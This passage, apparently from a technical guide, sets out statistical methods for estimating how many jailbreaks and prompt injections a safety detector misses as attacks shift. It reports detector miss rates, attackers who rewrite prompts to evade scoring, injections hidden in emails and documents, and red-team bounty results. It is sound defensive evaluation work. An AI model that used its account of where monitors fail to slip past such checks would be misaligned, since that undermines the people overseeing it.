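Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) wanted to know how well a lung-cancer model developed on a clinical trial would work for everyone eligible for screening. Their paper, *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, sets out the two assumptions. The first is that inputs with the same features have the same chance of each outcome in both populations. This can hold almost exactly if the features include a prompt's full text and the label records whether the prompt attempts an override. It can fail if the features are a short numerical summary, since a harmless old story and a new jailbreak may have the same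 summary. It also fails if the label records whether an attack worked and the developer has since retrained the model.

The second assumption is that every kind of input in the new traffic had some chance of appearing in the old collection. If the old collection has no prompts in Zulu, no weighting can make it represent Zulu attacks. The classifier that estimates the weights may also separate old inputs from new ones so well that the weights become useless, as happened in Leong's tests of safety classifiers.

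The operator has to decide which kind of shift is more plausible because, as Garg and colleagues point out, the same observations can fit several assumptions that call for different corrections. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, label shift implies that a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia during an epidemic, whereas covariate shift implies that the probability stays the same. A wave of jailbreaks resembles the epidemic, so label shift seems more plausible, at least for features as crude as a detector score.

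### How many labels a weighted sample is worth

Weighting makes an estimate less precise, because a few labels may have to represent most of the attacks. To see by how much, suppose each label has weight wᵢ and an outcome with variance σ². The variance of the weighted average is

σ² × (sum of wᵢ²) / (sum of wᵢ)²

An unweighted average of n labels has variance σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

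effective sample size = (sum of wᵢ)² / (sum of wᵢ²)

Suppose an operator has 1,000 labelled attacks, 900 from an old family and 100 from a newer one, and the new mix is 10% old and 90% new. Each old-family label gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11, and each new-family label gets 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 8,111, so

effective sample size = 1,000² / 8,111 ≈ 123

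If the false negative rate is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 1,000 equally weighted labels.

When the weights depend only on the family, the formula for the effective sample size simplifies to 1 divided by the sum of (share² / number of labels) over the families. It can be used to decide which family to label next. Another 100 labels from the newer family would double the effective sample size to about 246, while another 900 from the old family would leave it at 123.

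The formula is only a rule of thumb, because it assumes outcomes vary equally in every family. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives it more generally with the delta method, but still has to drop the dependence on the quantity being estimated. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) argues that the derivation needs so many approximations that the result is hard to consider even reasonable.

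In the example, if the old family had AutoDAN's FNR of 6.4% and the newer one had SAA's 88.6%, the weighted sample would be as precise as a random sample of about 193 attacks, well above the effective sample size of 123. It would be more precise because the operator knows the mix, while the mix in a random sample would vary by chance. It is safer to calculate the standard error of the FNR directly and use the effective sample size as a warning.

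Weights from a classifier can be far more uneven than weights for two families. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) links small effective sample sizes to data with many features, and recommends selecting a smaller set of features before computing the weights. This helps only if the operator keeps the features that distinguish attacks the detector catches from those it misses.

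### Clipping large weights

A common way to limit the effect of very large weights is to clip them, replacing any weight above a chosen maximum with that maximum. *Effect of covariate shift on multi-class classification of Fermi-LAT sources* (2023), which uses known gamma-ray sources to classify unknown ones, shows the effective sample size falling as the maximum rises.

In the example of 1,000 attacks, clipping the weights at 3 would raise the effective sample size from 123 to 176, but it would also cut the newer family's share of the weighted sample from 90% to 75%. With the AutoDAN and SAA rates, the estimated FNR would drop from 80% to 68%. The standard error without clipping was only about 3 points, so this 12-point drop would make the estimate much worse.

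Clipping makes more sense when a large weight is probably a mistake, for example when a classifier is 99.9% sure that one odd prompt is new. Even then, the operator should report the FNR for several maximum weights. If the FNR keeps rising as the maximum rises, the heavily weighted prompts are mostly attacks the detector missed, and reviewers should collect more prompts like them.

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) describes a less abrupt method, which fits a curve to the largest weights and replaces them with smoother values. The curve is also a diagnostic, because if its tail is too heavy, even the effective sample size is unreliable. A single large weight missing from the sample could have changed it greatly.

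### Doubly robust estimates

Weighting fails if the weights are wrong. The operator could instead train a model to predict the chance m(x) that input x is an attack, apply it to new traffic, and add up the predictions for inputs that the detector passed. That fails if the predictions are wrong. A doubly robust estimate combines the two:

missed attacks as a share of new traffic = average of m(x) × passed(x) over new inputs + average of w(x) × (y(x) − m(x)) × passed(x) over old labelled inputs

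passed(x) is 1 if the detector did not flag the input and 0 if it did, w(x) is the importance weight, and y(x) is the label. The first average uses the predictions, and the second corrects for their errors, measured on the old labels. The result is missed attacks as a share of traffic. Leaving passed(x) out of both averages gives all attacks as a share of traffic, and dividing the missed share by this total share gives the FNR. Without the weights, this method would be prediction-powered inference.

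Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, give the reason it works. The remaining bias is an average of the error in the weights multiplied by the error in the predictions. If every weight is 20% too low and every prediction is 10% too high, the estimate is off by only 2%. If either the weights or the predictions are exactly right, the bias is zero. (The theory also requires the operator to train both models on different data from the data they are applied to.)

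For detectors trained on cheap labels, such as a judge's, Shi and colleagues estimate the error rate of the ideal model that unlimited cheap labels would produce. A small error in learning that model changes decisions only for inputs that score close to the threshold, so they add a correction based on those inputs. An operator who wants the error rate of one fixed detector does not need this correction, because that detector's decisions are already known.

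Double robustness protects against a mistake in one model, but a new kind of attack is likely to cause mistakes in both. The prediction model would classify the attacks as benign, and the old collection would have no similar attacks to weight up. Both errors would be large on the same inputs, so their product would not be small.

Rare attacks also make the correction noisy. If one of the 20,000 old inputs is a missed attack with a weight of 30 and a prediction near zero, it adds 30 / 20,000, or 0.15 percentage points, to the estimated share. In 10 million exchanges, that is 15,000 attacks. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) notes that most of the theory describes what happens as samples grow without limit, which doesn't help much when an operator has only a handful of labelled misses.

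### Carrying attack shares over by score band

The simplest version of covariate-shift weighting uses only the detector's score. Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, describe how Pinterest does this to measure how often users see a given kind of content. Pinterest divides a model's scores into ten bands and labels one large sample to estimate the share of positives in each band. For any new group of users, it then calculates

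prevalence = sum over bands of (band's share of the group's views × share of positives in the band)

Pinterest gets the first factor from the logs, so it can measure hundreds of experiments without new labels. A batch of labels from a language model typically takes 10 to 24 hours.

Xu and colleagues compared the method's estimates of prevalence with estimates from new labels in several experiments. When Pinterest changed only a menu icon, neither estimate changed significantly, as expected. Both estimates fell when Pinterest filtered out high-scoring items, but the one based on score bands fell too much.

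| Filtered category | Drop measured with new labels | Drop estimated from score bands |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 points | 1.03 points |
| Second | 0.31 points | 0.49 points |

The paper says that every score-band estimate fell within the 95% interval of the new labels, but one estimate, 0.87%, was below its interval of 0.91% to 1.11%. Pinterest altered the published figures for confidentiality, so the exact size of the discrepancy means little. Chance could explain part of it. Filtering could also have caused it by changing the share of positives within the remaining bands, which the method assumes is constant.

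In a third experiment, new labels showed no significant change, while estimates that reused the band shares showed a small drop of about 0.16 points that was consistent from day to day. That consistency is good evidence that the scores changed, but it cannot confirm that the share of positives in each band stayed the same, because every day's estimate used the same shares.

For jailbreaks, the share of exchanges in each score band that are attacks can change just because attacks become more common, as a judge's precision does. The example of 10 million exchanges has 2,000 caught attacks, 950 near misses and 990 low-score attacks, or 3,940 in total. If the number of attacks tripled to 11,820 and their scores followed the same pattern, the old band shares would give only about 5,560 attacks, a rise of 41% instead of 200%. Label shift would be the right assumption in this case.

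Attackers who learn to get low scores for their attacks break both assumptions. Suppose the number of attacks stays at 3,940, but attackers rewrite 1,500 of the attacks the detector used to catch until they get low scores. The table shows what the operator would estimate from last month's band shares, even if those shares were exactly right.

| Band | Exchanges | Last month's attack share | Estimated attacks | True attacks |
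|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,500 | 40% | 1,400 | 500 |
| Near misses | 95,000 | 1% | 950 | 950 |
| Low scores | 9,901,500 | 0.01% | 990 | 2,490 |

The true FNR has risen from 49% to 87%, but the method estimates 58%. The number of attacks also appears to have fallen by 15%. These errors arise because the method treats each rewritten prompt as an ordinary low-score exchange, with a one-in-10,000 chance of being an attack. A label-shift correction would do even worse, leaving the FNR at 49%, because it assumes that attacks score as they did before and there are no families to distinguish.

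Pinterest has less of this problem with some of its content. The study's categories include recipes and gardening, and people who post recipes have no reason to make a model misclassify them, unlike jailbreak writers who can see which prompts get refused.

Labelling the flagged exchanges again would correct the first row of the table and raise the estimated FNR to 80%. The rest of the error is in the low-score band, where the 1,500 rewritten attacks are spread among 9.9 million exchanges. A new random sample of 7,000 from that band would contain fewer than two attacks on average and have a 17% chance of containing none.

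## Attacks unlike any in the labelled data

Reweighting can correct for changes in the shares of known attack families. But a family with no labelled examples has no results to weight, so the weighted false negative rate covers only the other families.

### The range of possible error rates

Let u be the share of all attacks that come from unseen families. Then

FNR = (1 − u) × FNR of known families + u × FNR of unseen families

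The last term can be anything from 0 to u, so the overall FNR is between (1 − u) × known FNR and (1 − u) × known FNR + u. The table uses a known FNR of 20%, which was MTK's FNR on the first mix in the previous section.

| Share of attacks from unseen families (u) | Lowest possible FNR | Highest possible FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| 10% | 18% | 28% |
| 30% | 14% | 44% |

The upper limit is realistic. On Llama 3, MTK missed 499 of 500 SAA prompts, so an operator whose labelled data contained no SAA prompts would have been almost exactly at the upper limit once SAA attacks appeared.

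A few labels help a lot when u is large. Suppose u is 30%, and reviewers find ten attacks from the new family, six of which the detector missed. The exact 95% interval for that family's FNR is 26% to 88%, which narrows the range for the overall FNR from 14–44% to 22–40%. The ten have to be a random sample of the family, not only attacks that the detector flagged.

### Estimating the share of new attacks

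The range is only useful if the operator has some idea of u. The Good–Turing estimator, published in 1953, gets one from the families that appear exactly once in a random sample of attacks:

share of attacks from families absent from the sample ≈ families seen exactly once / attacks in the sample

An attack family that appears only once in the labelled data could easily have been missed, so many such families suggest that many others were missed. If 12 families appear once each among 200 labelled attacks, an estimated 6% of attacks (12/200) come from families not in the data.

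Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply this ratio to software testing and call it a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the ratio was at least as large as the true share in only 53% of samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds for any mix of families but is very loose for small samples. At 95% confidence, the true share is within 36 percentage points of the estimate with 200 attacks, and within about five points with 10,000.

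The source of the sample matters even more. As Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out, the ratio means something different when a program searches for bugs than when ordinary users run into them, because the two encounter each bug at different rates. Likewise, if an operator counts families only among flagged attacks, the ratio estimates the probability that the next flagged attack will come from a new family, and the sample excludes any family the detector never flags.

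In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper bound that a tester can check after every new example, stopping once the bound is low enough. They assume that the inputs come from a fixed distribution, so the chance of meeting a new kind of failure can only fall as testing continues. That chance can rise again whenever somebody invents a new kind of jailbreak. An estimate of u therefore applies only to the period the sample came from, and an operator also needs an alarm for new sources of attack, such as the one that *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tests on streams of prompts.

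The estimate also depends on how finely reviewers divide attacks into families, since with narrower families, more of them appear only once. Li and colleagues let the tester count a failure as new if the existing fixes would not address it. For a detector, reviewers could similarly count an attack as new if they have no good reason to expect a known family's FNR to apply to it.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

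Researchers can simulate a new family of attacks by training a detector without a known family and then testing it on that family. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) withheld entire datasets in this way. The study combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads, such as an email.

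Fomin merged the smallest collection into a similar one, leaving 17, then trained a linear probe on 16 of them and tested it on the other, repeating this for each collection. When training and test prompts came from the same collections, as is usual, the probe's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.996. When the test collection was left out of training, it was 0.912. On three other models, the drop was between 0.080 and 0.165.

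The results varied widely between collections. This table shows the probe's FNR on Llama 3.1 8B for the six that contain only attacks.

| Collection left out | Type of attack | Attacks | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Injections in the output of software tools | 1,054 | 1.1% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 520 | 9.2% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 10,114 | 20.6% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 9,998 | 28.6% |
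| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 1,034 | 44.2% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 400 | 57.2% |

The pattern does not hold across models. The probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks on Llama 3.1 8B but none of them on Qwen 3.5 2B.

One likely reason for the drop is that 11 of the 17 collections are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier can do well on them just by recognising the collection. Fomin trained a classifier that correctly identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time. This cannot be the full explanation, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five collections that mix attacks with benign prompts. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the training data, changed accuracy on the left-out collections by less than two points.

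A test like this is too easy if a dataset similar to the one left out stays in the training data. When Fomin left out both collections of harmful requests together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Leaving out two jailbreak collections together made little difference (70.8% to 69.8%), perhaps because the training data still included other collections containing jailbreaks.

Similarity may also explain a much better result in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026). Its detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from families left out of training, with no false positives. But all four families aimed to extract the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. The benign prompts used for training and testing also came from the same pool, so the detector may have succeeded partly by recognising that pool.

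An FNR from a left-out dataset should be reported with its FPR, like any other FNR. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compared two detectors on new datasets. One had a mean FNR of 16.7% and a mean FPR of 47.3%, and the other had 26.1% and 32.6%, so it is hard to say which is better. Fomin also reports results at fixed FPRs, where the probe missed 37% of jailbreaks from left-out collections at an FPR of 4.4%, 44% at 3.0%, and 80% at 0.4%. Most operators want an FPR below 0.4%.

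The FNR for new families, the missing term in the formula for the overall FNR, is probably higher than these results suggest. With a known FNR of 20% and a u of 10%, the rates in the table would put the overall FNR between 18.1% and 23.7%, instead of between 18% and 28%. But six datasets are a small sample. Even if the next one were exchangeable with them, it would have about a one-in-seven chance of being harder than all six. Attackers also keep the prompts that get through, whereas nobody chose these datasets for their ability to fool this probe. Fomin warns that the method does not measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

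### One threshold for several types of attack

Someone who bought a detector can't retrain it with a dataset left out, but they can set a threshold once and measure how the FNR changes from one type of attack to another. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three published detectors this way, ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. It set each detector's threshold to give an FPR of 1% on 399 benign prompts and kept that threshold for five test sets.

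One of the five sets is the collection that supplied those benign prompts, so it involves no change. Another contains only benign prompts that use words common in injections. The table gives the FNR on the four sets with attacks.

| Test set | Attacks | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections typed as prompts (original collection) | 263 | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
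| Harmful text hidden in documents | 60 | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Task-changing instructions hidden in documents | 150 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 396 | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

The FNR ranged from 1% to 97%, but the FPR changed too. On the benign prompts in the jailbreak set, it was 1.3% for ProtectAI-v2, 16.6% for the larger Prompt Guard and 19.6% for the smaller one. The detector with the 1.0% FNR therefore had nearly 17 times the intended FPR. On the set without attacks, the detectors flagged between 13% and 46% of prompts.

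When Biswas reset the thresholds to give an FPR of 1% on benign documents, the three detectors missed 96% to 100% of the hidden task-changing instructions. Their AUROCs on that set were between 0.42 and 0.63, close to the 0.5 of random guessing, so no threshold would have worked well. A language model used as a judge missed 80.5% of the same attacks with its original threshold, but its AUROC was 0.909 and its FPR only 0.1%, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them at an acceptable FPR. An operator who finds a high FNR on a new type of attack should check the AUROC before deciding whether to recalibrate the detector or replace it.

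The definition of an attack also affected these results. Biswas first counted every instruction hidden in a document as an attack, including harmless ones such as a request for a book recommendation. The final test sets exclude the harmless instructions because a detector is arguably right to let them through.

### Near-certain scores on missed attacks

Biswas also measured how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack, by averaging one minus the score over the missed attacks. This average was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were at least ten misses. Sending inputs with middling scores for human review would therefore not have caught these attacks.

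This finding is weaker than it sounds. A missed attack has to score below the threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so the measure could never have been lower than 0.972. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, two to thirty times lower than the threshold.

Low scores alone also don't make missed attacks hard to find by stratified sampling, because that depends on how an attack ranks among benign inputs. If only 1% of benign inputs score above 0.004, an attack that scores 0.002 may still be near the top. AUROC is a better guide to ranking, but it is just as discouraging for the hidden task-changing instructions.

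### Why calibration error hides missed attacks

Some developers report a detector's calibration error, which measures how well its scores match the actual share of attacks. The usual method sorts inputs into bins by score and finds the gap between each bin's average score and its share of attacks. It then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of inputs in each bin. Biswas proves that this error can be close to zero even if the detector confidently misses every attack.

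Suppose a bin holds n of the N inputs, and m of those n are missed attacks with scores near zero. They raise the bin's share of attacks by m/n. The bin's weight is n/N, so they add at most

(n / N) × (m / n) = m / N

to the calibration error. Over all bins, missed attacks can add no more than their share of all inputs. In the example of 10 million exchanges with 1,940 missed attacks, that is 0.0002. If the detector missed all 3,940 attacks, it would still be only 0.0004.

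When the larger Prompt Guard model was tested on harmful text hidden in documents, its calibration error was 0.062 on all inputs and 0.907 on the attacks alone. Attacks made up 60 of the 838 inputs, and 0.907 × 60 / 838 is 0.065, so nearly all of the difference comes from averaging in the benign inputs. If attacks were one input in 1,000, the same error on attacks would contribute only 0.0009 to the overall calibration error.

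The detector missed only 22% of these attacks, so the figure of 0.907 is not an FNR either. Most of the attacks had low scores that were still above the threshold of 0.004. Calibration error on attacks alone shows whether people can read the scores as probabilities, but the operator still has to measure the FNR at the chosen threshold.

### How far the injection results apply to jailbreaks

The high FNRs for injections are not good estimates of the FNRs for jailbreaks. An injection can change a model's task without asking for anything harmful, whereas most jailbreaks contain a harmful request that a detector may recognise. All three detectors did much better on jailbreaks, which Biswas describes as close to what the detectors were built to catch.

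For the same reason, the low FNRs on jailbreaks are poor evidence of how many new jailbreaks would be missed. In the tests by Fomin, the larger Prompt Guard missed 51.5% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 0.4%, whereas here it missed 1.0% at an FPR of 16.6%. The prompts and thresholds both differed, so the results do not conflict, but either one alone would be misleading about the detector.

The proof about calibration error does apply to jailbreaks, since it requires only that attacks are rare. Jailbreaks also show the variation between types of attack, as MTK's detection rates varied about as widely across jailbreak families.

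A known family can still contain attacks unlike the labelled ones. Tehabsim and colleagues noticed that the SAA prompts they had been given all shared one underlying request and differed mainly in their suffixes, so they built a second set with 850 different requests to check whether their results held for the family more generally. An operator whose 500 labelled attacks are variations on one request should treat attacks in that family that make other requests as at least partly unseen.

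### What paid red-teamers found

Every test so far uses attacks that had already been collected. Red-teamers, people who attack a system at its owner's invitation, can produce new ones. Cunningham and colleagues offered them rewards of up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign, to break four versions of Anthropic's system. The red-teamers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if the answers it got to more than five of the eight questions were harmful under the grading rubric described in the first section.

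The counts are small, so the rates are uncertain. If discoveries happen independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives an exact confidence interval for the rate, as the binomial does for false positives.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
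| Single detector of whole exchanges | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals include every rate from 10.0 to 20.5 per million, so the systems could be equally hard to break. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a difference, but a direct comparison of the first and last systems is also inconclusive. If both had the same true rate, the first would account for at least 13 of their combined 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time.

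Cunningham and colleagues also stress that nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Four attacks on the earlier design did. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 such attacks on average, with a 32% chance of finding none. The final system may well be much better, but these counts are too small to show it.

The intervals are probably too narrow as well, because someone who finds one vulnerability may then find variations of it. Anthropic also changed the campaign for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants sample questions with their grading rubrics, and no longer deducting queries from a credit allowance. Without the allowance, participants may have sent more queries for each idea, which would lower the discovery rate even if the detector were no better. The sample questions and rubrics could have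 raised it.

### Why the discovery rate is not a false-negative rate

The rate of one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, or 0.0005%, is not the share of attacks the system missed, because the queries include drafts and failed attempts, and a red-teamer may send thousands of them while developing one method. An attack that gets answers to four of the eight questions does not count as a vulnerability, although it got past the system four times. In a separate test on about 7,000 stored red-team exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues found that their best linear probe, used alone, let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. That figure is more like an FNR, and it is nearly 3,000 times higher than 0.0005%.

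The denominator also depends partly on the detector under test, because Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from participants whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. They did this to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes.

The discovery rate measures how much searching a particular group of people needed under particular conditions, but the FNR depends on what attackers do afterwards. Suppose a red-teamer finds one attack that always works on a detector with an FNR of 20%. If nobody else learns of it, the FNR in traffic hardly changes. If it leaks and makes up 10% of all attacks, the FNR rises to 28%, the upper limit in the earlier table, while the discovery rate stays the same.

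Red-teaming still adds to what labelled data can provide, because participants search for whatever this particular detector misses. One success proves that a gap exists, and the operator can use its examples to measure the FNR on a previously unseen attack family. The campaigns also give a rough idea of the effort an attacker needs. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one vulnerability, which took its finder 30 hours. With only one discovery, the 95% interval for the average search time is about 310 to 69,000 hours per vulnerability.

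Those hours apply only to people with similar skills and tools. No participant in the bounty programme found an attack that made the two-stage system answer all eight questions in the required detail. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

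## Tracking error rates as attacks change

An estimated FNR describes the attacks of one period and goes out of date as attackers change their methods. Piet and colleagues used JailbreaksOverTime, a benchmark that orders attacks by when they appeared, to measure how quickly this happens.

### Ten months of attacks in order

The benchmark has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from WildChat, and 900 of the jailbreaks are the relabelled ones from Reddit, Discord and other sites. For privacy reasons the researchers could not use a company's traffic, so they simulated the other 3,000 jailbreaks from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people shared reusable jailbreaks and voted on them.

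They drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Each draw was equally likely to imitate a novice or an experienced user. Novices pick a jailbreak in proportion to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), and experienced users in proportion to how fast its net votes are rising. Suppose one jailbreak has 300 net votes and gains one a day, while another has 100 and gains nine. The novice picks the first jailbreak 75% of the time and the experienced user picks it 10% of the time, so the first jailbreak makes up 42.5% of the draws on average.

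Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month and tested it only on later prompts. A random split would have put copies of nearly every jailbreak in both the training and test data, and operators can't train on future attacks. At an FPR of 0.1%, the detector's FNR rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

They then retrained the detector every week, either on human labels or on its own decisions. The table gives average FNRs over the test period.

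| Training | FNR at 1% FPR | FNR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The researchers repeated these experiments with ten random seeds, and the margin was two percentage points for the first row and below 0.1 for the others. They ran their other experiments only once, so small differences between those results mean little.

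### When self-training stops working

Piet and colleagues retrained the detector on its own labels. Each week, the detector labeled that week's prompts, and the researchers trained a new version on everything collected so far, treating the labels as correct. This works if attacks change slowly, because most new variants still score above the threshold. The detector then labels them correctly and learns their wording before the next change.

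With only one week of human labels to start from, the benefit of self-training disappeared. At an FPR of 1%, the detector had an FNR of 2.0% without retraining. Retraining it on its own labels gave 2.5% if done weekly and 3.3% if done monthly, while monthly retraining on human labels gave 0.2%. Self-training also failed to help a detector that needs less compute, in which the researchers trained only a final layer on top of a fixed language model. Its FNR was 3.6% without retraining, 4.4% with its own labels and 0.1% with human labels.

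Sudden changes are harder still. The self-trained detector caught only 9% of AutoDAN attacks and 12% of attacks from GCG, a program that optimises suffixes. Neither kind appears in the benchmark.

For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a monitor that classifies a prompt by its effect. If the model's response is harmful, a second model separates the jailbreak template from the request. The monitor then tries the template with ten other harmful requests and counts the kinds of harm in the responses. At an FPR of 1%, it caught 81.5% of the benchmark's jailbreaks, fewer than the self-trained detector. But it caught 40% of the AutoDAN attacks and 59% of the GCG attacks, and about 43% of the benchmark attacks that the self-trained detector missed. That makes it a good second detector for choosing which exchanges people should label.

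### Why a detector cannot measure its own misses

A detector's own labels can be good enough to train on, but they can't be used to estimate its FNR. The detector labels every attack it misses as benign, so its FNR measured against those labels is always zero.

Suppose 1,000 attacks arrive in a week. The detector misses 1% of the 900 familiar ones and 88% of the 100 new ones, or 97 in total. Its true FNR is 9.7%, but by its own labels there were only 903 attacks and it caught them all, so its FNR appears to be zero. The operator could retrain the detector and use the new version to relabel the same week. If the new version recognised six of the nine familiar misses and none of the other 91 misses, the original detector's FNR would appear to be 0.7%. The new version would also have learned from 97 attacks labelled as benign.

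Piet and colleagues could tell when self-training worked because they had separate labels for the whole ten months. An operator needs at least a sample of such labels to do the same.

### How far the benchmark's rates carry over

The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks use only 74 distinct exploits, because two of the 76 available were never drawn. Each exploit appears about 41 times on average, with different harmful requests. If the correlation between the detector's decisions on copies of one exploit is 0.5, the formula for inputs from the same user gives an effective sample size of about 145. A 28-day window contains 280 of these prompts, and 5.5% of them is about 15, which could all be copies of a single exploit. The rise in the FNR is therefore good evidence that a fixed detector can become outdated, but weak evidence about how fast.

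The share of attacks in the benchmark, about 17%, is also far higher than in ordinary traffic, which makes the attack labels used for self-training more accurate. With an FPR of 0.1% and an FNR of 0.3%, about 99.5% of the prompts that the detector labels as attacks in the benchmark are attacks. In traffic with one attack per 1,000 prompts, only about half would be. Self-training might still work with such labels, but the benchmark does not test this.

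Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it, and they leave out attacks spread over several messages. An attacker who tests prompts against the detector could change them faster than the site's users changed theirs. The prompts are from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current attacks, but they do show why an operator has to keep measuring.

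### A fixed sample every week

To see a trend, the operator has to collect labels the same way every time. In the example of 10 million exchanges a month, the operator could split the 10,000 labels evenly over four weeks. Each week, reviewers would label random samples of 250 flagged exchanges, 500 near misses and 1,750 low-score exchanges.

Reviewers should also label exchanges that look suspicious for other reasons, such as those a second detector flags, but these need a separate stratum. If reviewers checked a whole group of 60 and found 40 attacks, the group would add 40 to the estimate. If those 40 were instead counted in the random low-score sample, where each label represents 1,414 exchanges, they would add more than 56,000.

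After an update, the operator should keep the old detector in shadow deployment for a few weeks to tell whether a change in the FNR comes from the detector or from the traffic.

Delays can bias the most recent estimate because difficult exchanges take longer to label. Suppose five of the 500 near misses (1%) are attacks, but reviewers have labeled only 400 so far and found two of the five. The estimated share is then 0.5%, and the week's FNR appears to be 19% instead of 32%. The operator can avoid this by waiting until the whole batch is labeled and assigning each label to the week of the exchange, not the week of the review.

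### Long and short windows

One week's labels give a noisy estimate of the FNR. With the weekly sample above, its calculated standard error is 9.7 percentage points. Averaging over several weeks reduces the noise but makes the estimate slower to reflect a change.

In this table, the near-miss attacks suddenly double, which raises the true FNR from 32% to 49%. As in the original stratified estimate, the low-score stratum contributes no attacks.

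| Window | Standard error before the change | Average estimate one week later | Average estimate four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 9.7 points | 49% | 49% |
| 4 weeks | 4.9 points | 37% | 49% |
| 12 weeks | 2.8 points | 34% | 39% |

For a steady drift, the best window can be calculated. Let s be the standard error from one week of labels, d the weekly change in the FNR, and w the number of weeks in the window. The average lags the latest week by d × (w − 1) / 2, so

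mean squared error ≈ s² / w + (d × (w − 1) / 2)²

The first term is noise and the second is lag. Their sum is smallest when w² × (w − 1) = 2s² / d². With s at 9.7 points, the best window is about three weeks if the FNR rises by three points a week, and about six weeks if it rises by one. At the average pace in JailbreaksOverTime, about 0.14 points a week, the best window would be 22 weeks.

The operator doesn't know the drift in advance, so it is sensible to report both a short window and a long one. The long window is especially useful for the low-score stratum. If reviewers find no attacks there in one week, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 4,240 attacks a week. After 12 such weeks, the limit on the weekly average falls to about 350, but attacks that began last week could still exceed it.

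### Intervals that survive repeated checks

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value. If an operator computes a new interval from independent data every week for a year, there is a 93% chance that at least one of them will miss it.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that solves this problem. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true value:

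P(lower limit at t ≤ true value ≤ upper limit at t, for every t) ≥ 95%

The operator can therefore check after every label and stop at any time.

One way to build such a sequence is with imaginary bets. Suppose the operator wants to know whether the FNR exceeds 20% and labels a random sample of attacks one at a time. The operator starts with £1, multiplies it by 2.5 whenever the detector missed the attack, and multiplies it by 0.625 whenever the detector caught it. If the FNR is exactly 20%, the average multiplier is

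0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1

If the FNR is 20% or lower, the money does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of it ever reaching £20 is at most 1/20. Reaching £20 is therefore strong evidence that the FNR is above 20%, however often the operator looked. This takes roughly 14 labelled attacks if the true FNR is 50%, and more than 100 if it is 30%, even with multipliers chosen for that case. The confidence sequence comes from playing a similar game against every possible FNR and keeping the values for which the money has not reached £20.

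Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, turn confidence sequences into an alarm. The alarm sounds when

lower limit on error rate since deployment > upper limit on original error rate + tolerance

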